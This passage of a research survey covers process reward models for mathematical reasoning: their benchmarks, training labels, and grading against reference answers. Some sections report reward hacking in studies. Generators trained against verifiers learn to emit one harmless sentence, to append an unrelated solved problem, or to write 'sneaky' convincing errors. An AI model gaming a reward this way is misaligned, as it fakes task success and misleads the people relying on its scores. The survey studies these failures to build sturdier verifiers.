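The benchmark's main metric, PRMScore, combines an F1 score for wrong steps with one for correct steps. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For wrong steps, precision is the share of rejected steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the verifier rejects. Random guessing scored 50.0, people scored 83.8, and the best models in early 2025 scored 68.8.

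Two of PRMBench's categories test for redundant and circular steps, which can be true. A verifier trained only to find errors will accept them, and PRMBench counts this as a false positive. The strongest open step verifier scored 73.9 on soundness but 54.6 on these two categories. PRMBench's false positive rates therefore overstate how often verifiers accept false statements.

In a test of seven step verifiers, Song and colleagues found almost no correlation between a verifier's PRMScore and its accuracy in selecting from eight candidates per problem (rank correlation −0.05). Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMScore but was slightly more accurate than the verifier with the highest. However, all seven accuracies were within 2.4 percentage points of each other, so there was little difference for the PRMScore to predict.

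Several step verifiers in PRMBench were also worse at catching early errors than late ones, while the large general models did about equally well throughout. In ProcessBench, many of the first errors come within the first few steps, which makes the weak early scores described in the previous section more harmful to beam search.

### Do skewed labels make verifiers too lenient?

Agrawal and colleagues trace the acceptance of wrong steps partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because one wrong step makes a whole solution wrong. If each step had an independent 73.1% chance of being correct, six steps in a row would all be correct about 15% of the time.

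When the text offers no useful evidence either way, the best estimate for a verifier trained on such data is that a step has a 73% chance of being correct. With a cut-off of 50%, the verifier accepts the step. It rejects a step only if the evidence favours "wrong" by more than 2.7 to 1.

Many verifiers do accept too much. The table gives the share of correct and wrong PRMBench steps that each model judged correctly.

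| Model | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

GenPRM-7B is too strict and rejects almost half of the correct steps, which shows that step verifiers are not always lenient. Like ThinkPRM-7B, it is a generative verifier, which writes out its judgement. Its PRMScore of 50.5 is barely above chance, so strictness alone doesn't make a verifier good.

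I doubt that skewed labels are the main reason wrong steps win in selection. Best-of-N depends on the order of the candidates, so the harm comes from wrong steps that outscore correct ones. If the skew raised every score in the same way, that order would hardly change.

An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues also suggests causes other than label skew. They trained the Qwen verifier further on pairs of one correct and one wrong step, which removes the skew. The standard method, which judges each step separately, lowered the false positive rate only from 69.3% to 67.3%, while a method that compares the two steps in a pair lowered it to 61.8% on the same data. Balanced labels therefore helped less than the change of method. However, both versions started from an existing verifier, so using balanced data from the start might lower the rate by more than two points.

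### Training on pairs of steps

The comparison method is called contrastive training. The verifier sees two possible next steps for the same partial solution and learns to score the correct one higher. If the scores are r⁺ for the correct step and r⁻ for the wrong one, the loss to be minimised is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose a correct step scores 0.85, and a wrong step that is sound until a slip at the end scores 0.80. Standard training pushes the wrong step's score hard towards zero, which can also lower the scores of the sound reasoning that the two steps share. Contrastive training acts only on the difference between the two scores, which it widens.

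PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues used later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, the final root may be correct but doesn't yet follow from the first line. The added pairs raised the total to about 220,000 without new human labels.

Training began with pairs of steps that the verifier already separated clearly, then moved on to closer ones. It excluded pairs in which the verifier scored the wrong step higher, because these are hard to learn from reliably. But these cases do the most harm in selection, so the method has to improve on them indirectly.

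The full method, called PRISM, lowered the false positive rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the false negative rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. If errors were independent, the original verifier would accept every step of a sound ten-step solution 64% of the time, and the new one only 26%. The trade can still be worthwhile because false positives limit the accuracy of best-of-N, while false negatives mostly increase the number of candidates it needs.

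The PRMScore rose from 65.5 to 68.0, mostly because the verifier got better at spotting redundant and circular steps. Its score for those categories rose from 52.1 to 59.7, but its soundness score stayed at 71.0. This is roughly what one would expect, since the extra pairs teach the verifier to judge whether a step belongs at a given point, not whether it is true. On ProcessBench, F1 barely changed on GSM8K and MATH and fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench.

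Selection still improved, with Agrawal and colleagues reporting gains of up to 33% for best-of-N and 22% for beam search. Both methods used a verifier-weighted vote to choose the final answer. The gains were largest when a Llama model generated the candidates, rather than a Qwen model like the verifier. Selection and benchmark scores can improve independently because selection depends on ranking, while benchmark scores depend on a cut-off. The MATH comparison used only 100 problems, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

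### Style, logic and consistency

A lenient verifier accepts more wrong steps, but leniency doesn't explain which ones it accepts. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) changed the style and the logic of solutions separately to find the cues that verifiers use. GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench, and a pair of step verifiers, each with 7 billion parameters, scored every solution before and after the edits. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

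| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Numbers in the question changed, solution left alone | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

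Style had little effect on either verifier's scores. A reliable verifier should give very low scores when the question's numbers are changed, an unfounded assumption is added, or the question is swapped. Both verifiers missed some of these problems, but not the same ones. Skywork gave most solutions with an added assumption nearly their old score. Qwen penalised many of them heavily but accepted a substantial number.

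The results for swapped questions are harder to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues say Skywork reliably catches the mismatch, usually with a drop of about 0.8, while Qwen mostly misses it. But in the averages from their summary, shown above, Qwen reacts more strongly. The results for added assumptions are therefore better evidence that the two verifiers have different weaknesses.

Part of that difference may arise because Qwen's verifier was trained to find the first wrong step, while Skywork's was trained to estimate the chance that the solution will reach the right answer. One added sentence assumes that two numbers are greater than 20. If the later steps never use that assumption, the answer is as likely to be right as before, and Skywork's small penalty is reasonable. A developer who wants sound reasoning as well as a correct answer would still want a larger penalty.

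In the earlier paper *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across several reward models. Removing the problem statement had little effect on scores, while changing numbers or disrupting the flow of the reasoning had a large effect. They conclude that reward models score solutions mainly on coherence, rather than on whether the reasoning solves the problem.

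The table supports a version of this. Qwen's verifier does use the question, because its score collapses when the numbers in the question and the solution disagree. When the question is missing, the solution has nothing to contradict, and the score hardly changes. That isn't itself an error, since the solution is still correct for the original problem. But a verifier that mostly checks for contradictions will have trouble catching the error in the cosine example, where each step agrees with the one before and the false formula contradicts only a fact that the solution never mentions.

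### Are step verifiers "fluency detectors"?

Tiwari and colleagues call current step verifiers "fluency detectors", mainly because of what happened when they trained a generator with a step verifier's score as the only reward. They used reinforcement learning to train the generator, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

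With the Qwen verifier, the average score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The generator had learned to write a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no error, so a verifier that looks only for wrong steps has nothing to penalize. In the previous section, beam search exploited a similar weakness by filling solutions with true but useless steps.

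The score from a small Skywork verifier rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never got above about 4%. The generator wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the team had these solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. On problems from the 2025 exam, the average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rewording. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

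Training puts much more pressure on a verifier than selection does, because it changes the generator until high-scoring outputs become common. Best-of-N samples would rarely include a one-sentence answer, and a developer could easily filter out candidates with no final answer. The problems were also very hard for such a small generator. It could seldom have earned reward by solving them correctly, so it was easier to learn which outputs the verifier scored highly.

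The label "fluency detectors" is too strong for these results. If the verifiers measured only fluency, a fluent solution with the wrong numbers would keep its high score, but Qwen's verifier lowered such scores by 0.85 on average. Rewording the solutions hardly changed their scores, which also counts against the label, though less than it first appears to. GPT-4o's rewordings were presumably as fluent as the originals, so the test doesn't show how the verifiers would score clumsy but correct reasoning.

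Style did matter after training, when rewording removed 43% of the gain. Training may have produced phrases that the verifier overrates and that ordinary solutions seldom contain. The verifier's size could also explain the difference, since the first test used a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and the second used a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Tiwari and colleagues also found that text optimised against a verifier could greatly inflate the scores of flawed solutions, but this worked far better on the smallest verifier than on the two larger ones.

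Step verifiers check some kinds of consistency well and others badly. This is a problem for selection, because a wrong candidate can be accepted if it contains just one kind of error that the verifier misses.

### Errors shaped to convince

The errors in ProcessBench are ordinary mistakes that weren't intended to fool a verifier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a generator learns to make convincing errors in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They used grade-school word problems and models from the GPT-4 family. Their verifiers scored whole solutions instead of steps, but the errors would be just as relevant to a step verifier.

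At the start of each round of the experiment, the team trained a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, including some from earlier rounds. They then trained a generator to play two roles. Both roles earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the "sneaky" role.

Sneaky solutions from early rounds often had several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound and had one small flaw, such as an equation that didn't match the words of the problem. When GPT-4 rated short portions of these solutions, the average rating rose from round to round, but the worst portion's rating stayed very low. Averaging step scores would therefore tend to hide this kind of error, while taking the lowest score would expose it if the verifier recognised the flawed step.

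Human contractors, who had 45 seconds for each solution, also judged sneaky solutions from later rounds less accurately. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this was a pilot study with design flaws, so it is only weak evidence.

The verifiers also improved. Kirchner and colleagues tested them by training new generators to fool them, and these attacks took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. Larger verifiers were much harder to fool. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the generator's training compute, but some attacks still worked until the fifth round against verifiers with a thousandth. Later verifiers were also better at best-of-N, even when the team ensured that exactly half of the candidates were correct.

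A verifier as large as the generator did not become more robust over the rounds. The team suspects that a generator can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although poorly chosen training settings could also be the cause. The first explanation, if right, is a concern for systems that use one model to both write and score candidates.

Convincing errors can also appear in best-of-N, because developers often train the generator against a reward model first. The errors that remain after this training may be the kind that reward models miss, so selecting with a similar verifier would catch few of them.

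### Training a step verifier against an opponent

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies the same idea to step verifiers. One model is trained to rewrite a correct step from a MATH reference solution into a wrong but convincing one. It receives a reward of +1 if the new step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the verifier rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The verifier receives +1 for a correct judgement and −1 for a mistaken one. Both are Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

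An automatic check compares each rewritten step with the original, including its algebra, numbers and units, to determine whether the rewrite is really wrong. No human has to label the steps, but the method needs worked reference solutions. Half of the verifier's training steps are originals, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of its opponent so that the verifier can still detect simpler errors.

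One problem shows how the errors developed. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all odd faces double, and if it is even, all even faces halve. The task is to find the probability that the second roll is a 2.

| Training step | Error in the rewritten step |
| --- | --- |
| 500 | Counts three odd faces, although it lists only 1 and 3 |
| 1,000 | Doubles every face after an odd roll, not just the odd ones |
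| 3,000 | Finds the right probability for each case, then takes a plain average of the two |

The last error is much harder to spot than the first. The probability of a 2 is 1/3 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the correct answer is the weighted average, 2/9, rather than the plain average, 1/4.

Juneja and colleagues tested the verifier by having it guide four larger models through five sets of mathematics problems, with up to five attempts at each step. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier step verifier, but the 20 individual results in the paper average 2.3. The new verifier did about one point worse than the earlier one on MATH, which supplied the training problems, and about five points better on OlympiadBench. This suggests that it helps mainly by recognising unfamiliar errors,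 which is also where the verifiers in earlier sections did worst.

In a smaller comparison, a larger opponent improved results more than a larger verifier did. Harder errors may therefore help more than a more capable verifier, although the models in this test had at most 13 billion parameters.

The verifier still missed cases where a model used a theorem without checking its conditions. In one example, a model had to decide whether the sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n converges, where ⌊√n⌋ is the square root of n rounded down. It applied a test that requires the signs to alternate from each term to the next, and the verifier accepted this. But the signs come in runs, with three negative terms, then five positive ones, then seven negative ones. Juneja and colleagues point out the misused test but wrongly describe the sum as conditionally convergent. Each run adds or subtracts roughly 2, so the running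 total keeps swinging back and forth and the sum diverges.

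## How do reference answers shape the training of a verifier?

During training, developers use problems with reference answers to label the solutions that a verifier learns from, and errors in those labels can become errors in the verifier. New questions normally come without a reference answer. If one existed, the system could return it and wouldn't need a learned verifier.

The easiest way to label training data for a verifier is to compare each solution's final answer with the reference answer and give the whole solution one label. Outcome verifiers are trained this way. A step verifier usually needs a label for each step, which can come from people or from a model that finishes the solution many times from that step. Both ways of labeling steps also use reference answers.

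### Labels from continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer. To label a step, a model called the completer continues the solution from that point several times, and a program compares each final answer with the reference answer. These are called Monte Carlo labels, after the method of estimating a probability by random sampling. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the reference answer, while a hard label marks the step as correct if at least one does.

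The problem below, from *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. Since 10,101 = 3 × 7 × 13 × 37, the answer is 3 + 37 = 40. The counts are invented.

| Step | Sound? | Continuations that reach 40 | Soft label | Hard label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,101 = 3 × 3,367 | Yes | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | Correct |
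| 3,367 = 7 × 481 | Yes | 5 of 8 | 0.63 | Correct |
| 481 is prime, so the prime factors are 3, 7 and 481 | No | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | Correct |
| The sum is 3 + 481 = 484 | No | 0 of 8 | 0 | Wrong |

The third step is false, but two continuations recheck 481, factor it as 13 × 37, and recover. The hard labels therefore place the first error one step too late. A verifier that Xie and colleagues trained on hard labels scored the false claim about 481 at 89 out of 100.

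The opposite error occurs when a step is sound but the completer can't finish the problem. If each continuation from a sound step succeeds 10% of the time, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time, and the step gets the label "wrong". Using more continuations reduces this error but makes false positives more common. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 34% with eight continuations and 96% with 64.

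Wang, Li and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared hard labels with their own judgements of 160 steps from GSM8K. With four continuations per step, 86% of the hard labels were right, but accuracy fell as they added more continuations. Soft labels kept moving closer to their judgements, but verifiers trained on soft labels were no better than those trained on hard labels.

Soft labels estimated from only a few continuations are noisy. If the true chance of success is 50%, eight continuations will produce two or fewer successes, or six or more, about 29% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that training a verifier to match each observed fraction exactly can make it fit this noise. It suggests treating the label as a count of successes out of a known number of trials, so that training accounts for the small sample.

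Labels are much less accurate on harder problems. Xie and colleagues found that hard labels from seven Qwen completers agreed with the human labels in PRM800K only 61% to 67% of the time. Using a larger completer didn't reliably help. A stronger model fails less often after a sound step, but it also recovers from more mistakes. *SCAN* found that labels tended to place the first error too early on problems the completer rarely solved, and that a strong mathematics model tended to place it too late on problems it usually solved.

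### Labels from people

A person can mark a step as wrong even if the solution later recovers. Lightman and colleagues had people label steps in PRM800K as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral meant the step was valid but didn't make progress. For most of the data, the labelers stopped at the first negative step.

Even these labelers saw the correct final answer as a reference, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings. They didn't see a worked solution, because it might have biased them towards one method. Before the main phase, each person labeled 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Human labels therefore contain errors too, but these errors don't depend on whether a completer can solve the problem.

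### Searching for convincing wrong answers

Lightman and colleagues also used reference answers to decide which solutions people should read. Solutions with obvious mistakes add little to a verifier's training, so the team looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current verifier scored highly but which ended in the wrong answer. A wrong final answer means that at least one step is wrong, so the developers know before anyone reads such a solution that the verifier has overrated a step. A person then only has to find that step.

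A high score for a solution with a wrong final answer proves that the verifier made a mistake, provided the answer check is right. The check occasionally marks a correct answer as wrong. A low score for a solution with the right answer doesn't prove a mistake, because the solution's reasoning may be faulty.

Repeating the human labeling without this selection would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues measured the benefit in the small-scale setup described earlier, with labels from their largest step verifier. A small verifier scored 1,000 solutions to each problem, and the team chose a training set from the ones it rated most highly. Four-fifths of the set had wrong final answers. They compared how quickly accuracy rose with the amount of data and estimated that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling random solutions.

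The figure of 2.6 is a rough estimate from one setup. The largest selected set did slightly worse than the trend predicted, possibly because taking 200 of the 1,000 solutions to each problem left too little variety. The team also tried retraining the small verifier as new labels came in, but the process was unstable and the final verifiers were no better, although the main data collection had used retraining in each of its ten rounds.

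Selecting for wrong answers is also the main reason PRM800K has so few fully correct solutions, an imbalance discussed in the previous section. Only 13% of the solutions in the main phase ended correctly, compared with 85% in a small first phase that didn't use this selection.

### When a right answer hides wrong reasoning

A final-answer label counts a solution as correct even if faulty reasoning led to the right answer. Monte Carlo labels usually have the same weakness, because continuations from a faulty step in such a solution often reach the right answer too.

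Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared labeling methods by training 7-billion-parameter step verifiers on data from each. Their own Monte Carlo labels covered the same 860,000 solutions as the labels from the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that read each step. The table shows each verifier's average accuracy when selecting from eight candidates and its average F1 on ProcessBench, which tests how well a verifier finds the first wrong step.

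| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave by far the best F1 with the least data, but the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels gave the best selection accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to best-of-N tests counting only whether the selected answer is correct. A verifier that rightly gives a low score to a correct answer with faulty reasoning can therefore do worse on these tests than a more tolerant verifier.

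This explanation is plausible, but the differences in selection accuracy are small. All four verifiers also did worse than majority vote, which reached 66.2%. The differences in F1 are much larger and provide better evidence about the labels.

The verifiers' errors on hard problems also match the weaknesses of Monte Carlo labels. On OlympiadBench, the verifier trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels accepted 41% of the fully sound solutions, compared with 97% for the one trained on judge labels. Many sound steps in the Monte Carlo training data were probably labeled "wrong" because the completer couldn't finish the problem.

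Zhang and colleagues also tested verifiers on ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. For the 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems, the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 1.2% of them, and the one trained on human labels found it in 28.2%.

### Step verifiers that grade the final answer

A step verifier can work much like an outcome verifier. Four of the open step verifiers that Zhang and colleagues examined gave the lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The lowest step score has the most influence on a candidate's rank under the product or minimum rule, so these verifiers often ranked candidates by their final answers.

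Zhang and colleagues blame the common practice of tuning step verifiers to do well at best-of-N. Monte Carlo labels may also contribute. No steps follow the last one, so its label depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference answer. Earlier labels also depend on the completer's ability and on chance. The last step therefore has the least noisy label, which may be the easiest for a verifier to learn.

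Training on final answers alone can have a similar effect, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* found when developing a method that needs no continuations. In this method, the verifier estimates the probability pₜ that the solution contains an error by step t. The training combines these estimates into one probability that the whole solution is wrong:

P = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

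Training moves P towards 1 if the final answer is wrong and towards 0 if it is right. Suppose a solution's four step estimates are 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90. Their plain average is 0.49, but P is 0.65 when α = 1 and 0.89 when α = 0.2. A smaller α gives more weight to the steps that look worst. Using only the highest estimate failed because the verifier learned to make a meaningful prediction at the last step and trivial ones before it.

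With the weighted sum, a 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for one trained on Math-Shepherd's hard labels. In another experiment, each solution's single label came from human step labels, so a solution counted as wrong if any step was wrong. The verifier then came close to one trained on all the step labels. As in the earlier comparison by Lightman and colleagues, final-answer labels seem to do harm by approving faulty reasoning. Not knowing where an error was mattered less here. However, the closest match required choosing the α that scored best on the test itself.

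### Cleaning Monte Carlo labels

Since Monte Carlo labels and judge models make different kinds of mistakes, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both methods agreed on where its first error was, which left about 40% of the solutions. A verifier trained on these solutions was about as good at finding errors as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set, and clearly better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

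They then applied the filter to three million solutions and kept half. The resulting 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for one trained on human labels, though it had more than five times as much training data. It also beat majority vote by 1.4 percentage points when selecting from eight candidates. The filter can't remove errors that both methods make, and it may discard difficult solutions for which a correct label would be most useful.

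Xie and colleagues used a judge model more narrowly, to check whether each successful continuation had succeeded by explicitly correcting the step in question. If it had, they no longer counted that success in the step's favour. In the prime-factor example, the two continuations that rechecked 481 would count as failures, and the hard label would change to "wrong". This adjustment raised the verifier's ProcessBench F1 from 30.4 to 44.3.

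The judge can't correct the label of a sound step if every continuation from it failed. To handle these cases, Xie and colleagues replaced labels with the trained verifier's scores wherever the two differed strongly, then trained the verifier again. After three rounds, F1 reached 57.4. The method assumes that a strong disagreement usually means the label is wrong, so it could also reinforce the verifier's confident mistakes. The gain in selection was smaller. With eight candidates from a 14-billion-parameter generator, average accuracy rose from 71.5% with the original labels to 75.9%, almost the same as majority vote at 75.8%.

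A simpler remedy would be to require more than one successful continuation before calling a step correct, but when Zhang and colleagues raised the required number, their verifiers got worse at both selecting answers and finding errors. However, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that, on problems with images, steps labeled correct on the basis of very few successes act like wrong steps mislabeled as correct and harm training.

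The two findings may conflict because a low count is ambiguous. Two successes out of eight could mean that the completer recovered from a mistake, or that the step is sound and the problem is hard. *SCAN* separates these cases by dividing the completer's success rate after a step by its success rate from scratch, capped at 1. If the completer solves the prime-factor problem 75% of the time from scratch, the false claim about 481 gets a label of 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. On a problem the completer solves only 25% of the time, a step with the same count would get 1. The method uses these adjusted labels only near the first apparent error and hard labels elsewhere.

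*SCAN* trained a verifier on 197,000 solutions without human step labels. It reached an F1 of 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 for a verifier trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The lead came from the easier problem sets, and on OlympiadBench the *SCAN* verifier scored lower, at 45.9 against 50.7. The gain may also depend on the data or the implementation, because a verifier trained with the *SCAN* method scored only 29.1 in a comparison by *The Weakest Link Tells It All*.

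### Replacing the reference answer with repeated checks

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) labeled steps without reference answers. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. They then kept one written check that agreed with the vote on every step and used it to train a 14-billion-parameter generative verifier. The training data covered 8,000 problems, with eight solutions to each.

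For comparison, the team also trained verifiers on single checks and on checks by a model that was given the reference answer. The table shows ProcessBench F1 for verifiers that gave only verdicts and for those that also explained them.

| Source of labels | Verdicts only | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Check with the reference answer visible | 66.4 | 63.2 |
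| Vote of 16 checks, no reference answer | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Seeing the reference answer improved the labels, but voting improved them more. Rahman and colleagues think that a visible answer makes the checking model too lenient with faulty steps when the final answer is right, and too harsh on sound steps when the final answer is wrong. The scores alone can't confirm this explanation. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of hiding the answer from the effect of checking 16 times. For verifiers that give only verdicts, voting leads reference-guided labels by only 1.1 points.

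Better evidence that voting improves labels comes from 788 steps that the researchers labeled themselves without seeing the model's verdicts. Their judgements agreed with 89% of the voted labels and 76% of the single-check labels. Voting also raised F1 from 61.8 to 65.1 when a 14-billion-parameter model did the checking, so the gain doesn't require a checking model larger than the verifier. However, voting can't correct an error that most of the checks make.

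Without reference answers, developers also lose a reliable way to find such errors, which is to search for high-scoring solutions with wrong answers. Rahman and colleagues trained a generator with their verifier's verdict as the reward. Without strict format rules, the generator learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the verifier gave it full marks. The team could see the failure because accuracy fell almost to zero on test problems with reference answers.

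### Labels from formal proof tools

Formal tools can check a step without being given the answer, as long as the step is written in a formal language. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used two such tools. Z3 checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, and Isabelle checks mathematical proofs.

One of their examples has three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. The task is to decide whether C follows. It does, but this solution contains an error:

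1. A is true and A implies B, so B is true.
2. B is true and A implies B, so C is true.

The second step should have used the premise that B implies C. Z3 checks a step by searching for a case in which the statements the step uses are true but its conclusion is false. No such case exists for the first step. For the second step, A and B can be true while C is false, so it gets the label "wrong". A final-answer check would have accepted this solution because its final conclusion is correct.

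Kamoi and colleagues labeled 40,000 steps this way, half correct and half wrong, and trained verifiers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then tested the verifiers on ordinary written mathematics from ProcessBench. The chance that a verifier scored a random correct step above a random wrong one rose from 67% to 77% for Llama and from 76% to 86% for Qwen. Selection improved less. With seven candidates per problem, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% for Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% for Qwen.

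These comparisons measured gains over general models with no verifier training, so they don't show that formal labels are better than labels based on reference answers. On three sets of everyday reasoning puzzles, the formally trained Llama verifier averaged 80.0%, while two existing Llama step verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels averaged 74.0% and 77.2%. However, the Monte Carlo verifiers were trained only on mathematics, while the formally trained one was also trained on logic problems, which may be closer to these puzzles.

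Formal training can also make a verifier too strict. In one solution, a step rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which was harmless because the problem asked for a whole number. Training lowered the Llama verifier's score for that step from 1.00 to 0.68.

Formal tools can't check some important properties, such as whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), which trains verifiers for translations of problems into formal statements, combines the solver Z3 with a judge model. Z3 alone rejects a step if the translation can't be parsed or if the step makes a solvable problem contradictory. Otherwise the judge decides, and a second model settles conflicts between the judge and Z3. The method also plants errors in the training data by changing one statement in a translation and using Z3 to confirm that the meaning has changed, which gives the exact position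 of the error without relying on a judge. But it still labels complete translations by comparing them with a reference translation.

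## Is a verifier reliable when it can see the reference answer?

A verifier is much more reliable when it can see a correct reference answer, because it only has to compare two answers instead of solving the problem. In the earlier question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6, the correct answer is 33. A verifier with this reference can reject the wrong answer 41 by comparing the two numbers. Without it, the verifier would have to find the mistake, which is counting the common multiples of 4 and 6 twice.

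Developers grade outputs against reference answers to score benchmarks, reward a generator during training, and label training data for learned verifiers. Researchers also need this grading to measure how well a learned verifier selects, because a separate grader has to compare each selected answer with the reference. That grader's mistakes can distort any curve of accuracy against the number of candidates.

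### How grading errors distort an accuracy curve

Suppose a grader accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. A system with true accuracy A then has a measured accuracy of

tA + f(1 − A).

The measured gap between two systems is the true gap multiplied by t − f, where t is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports error rates for two kinds of verifier on MATH-500. A rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The table applies these rates to two hypothetical systems.

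| Grader | System with 60% true accuracy | System with 70% true accuracy | Measured gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No errors | 60.0% | 70.0% | 10.0 points |
| Rule-based | 53.8% | 62.7% | 9.0 points |
| Language model | 63.7% | 68.7% | 5.0 points |

Both graders still rank the systems correctly, but only because the calculation assumes the same error rates for each system. Selection can break that assumption. For example, if a learned verifier favours elaborately written answers, the grader might recognise 92% of the correct answers at N = 1 but only 78% at N = 100. If true accuracy rose from 70% to 75%, measured accuracy would fall from 64% to 59%, and the improvement would look like over-optimisation.

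The opposite mistake is also possible. If the grader and the learned verifier overrate the same wrong answers, the curve keeps rising while true accuracy falls. Judges share many errors. In one result from the synthesis, nine leading models used together as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

### Judges with and without a reference answer

The same model is considerably less accurate as a judge when the reference answer is removed from its prompt. *VerifyBench* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by roughly 5 to 18 percentage points, with Llama 3.3 70B dropping from 83.3% to 75.0%. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a larger drop on 500 test pairs, from 91.9% to 64.5% in balanced accuracy (the average of the judge's accuracies on right and wrong answers). Part of that difference arose because the correct answers in the test repeated the reference, which made them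 easy to recognize when the judge could see it.

The most detailed comparison is *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025). Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. The team dropped the 14% of responses on which these annotators reached no clear verdict.

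Five of the models then judged the responses with no reference, with the judge's own answer as the reference, or with a human-written one. Each judge had also answered the questions, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate those it had answered correctly from those it had not. The table shows agreement with the human verdicts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

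| Judge | Questions | No reference | Own answer | Human answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Solved | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Failed | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Solved | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Failed | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Solved | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Failed | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a human answer, the judges were not far above chance on questions they had failed. When given one, even the small Qwen model agreed with people more often than GPT-4o did without one. Kappa also depends on the mix of right and wrong responses, so GPT-4o's kappa of 0.81 on questions it had failed doesn't mean it judged them better than those it had solved.

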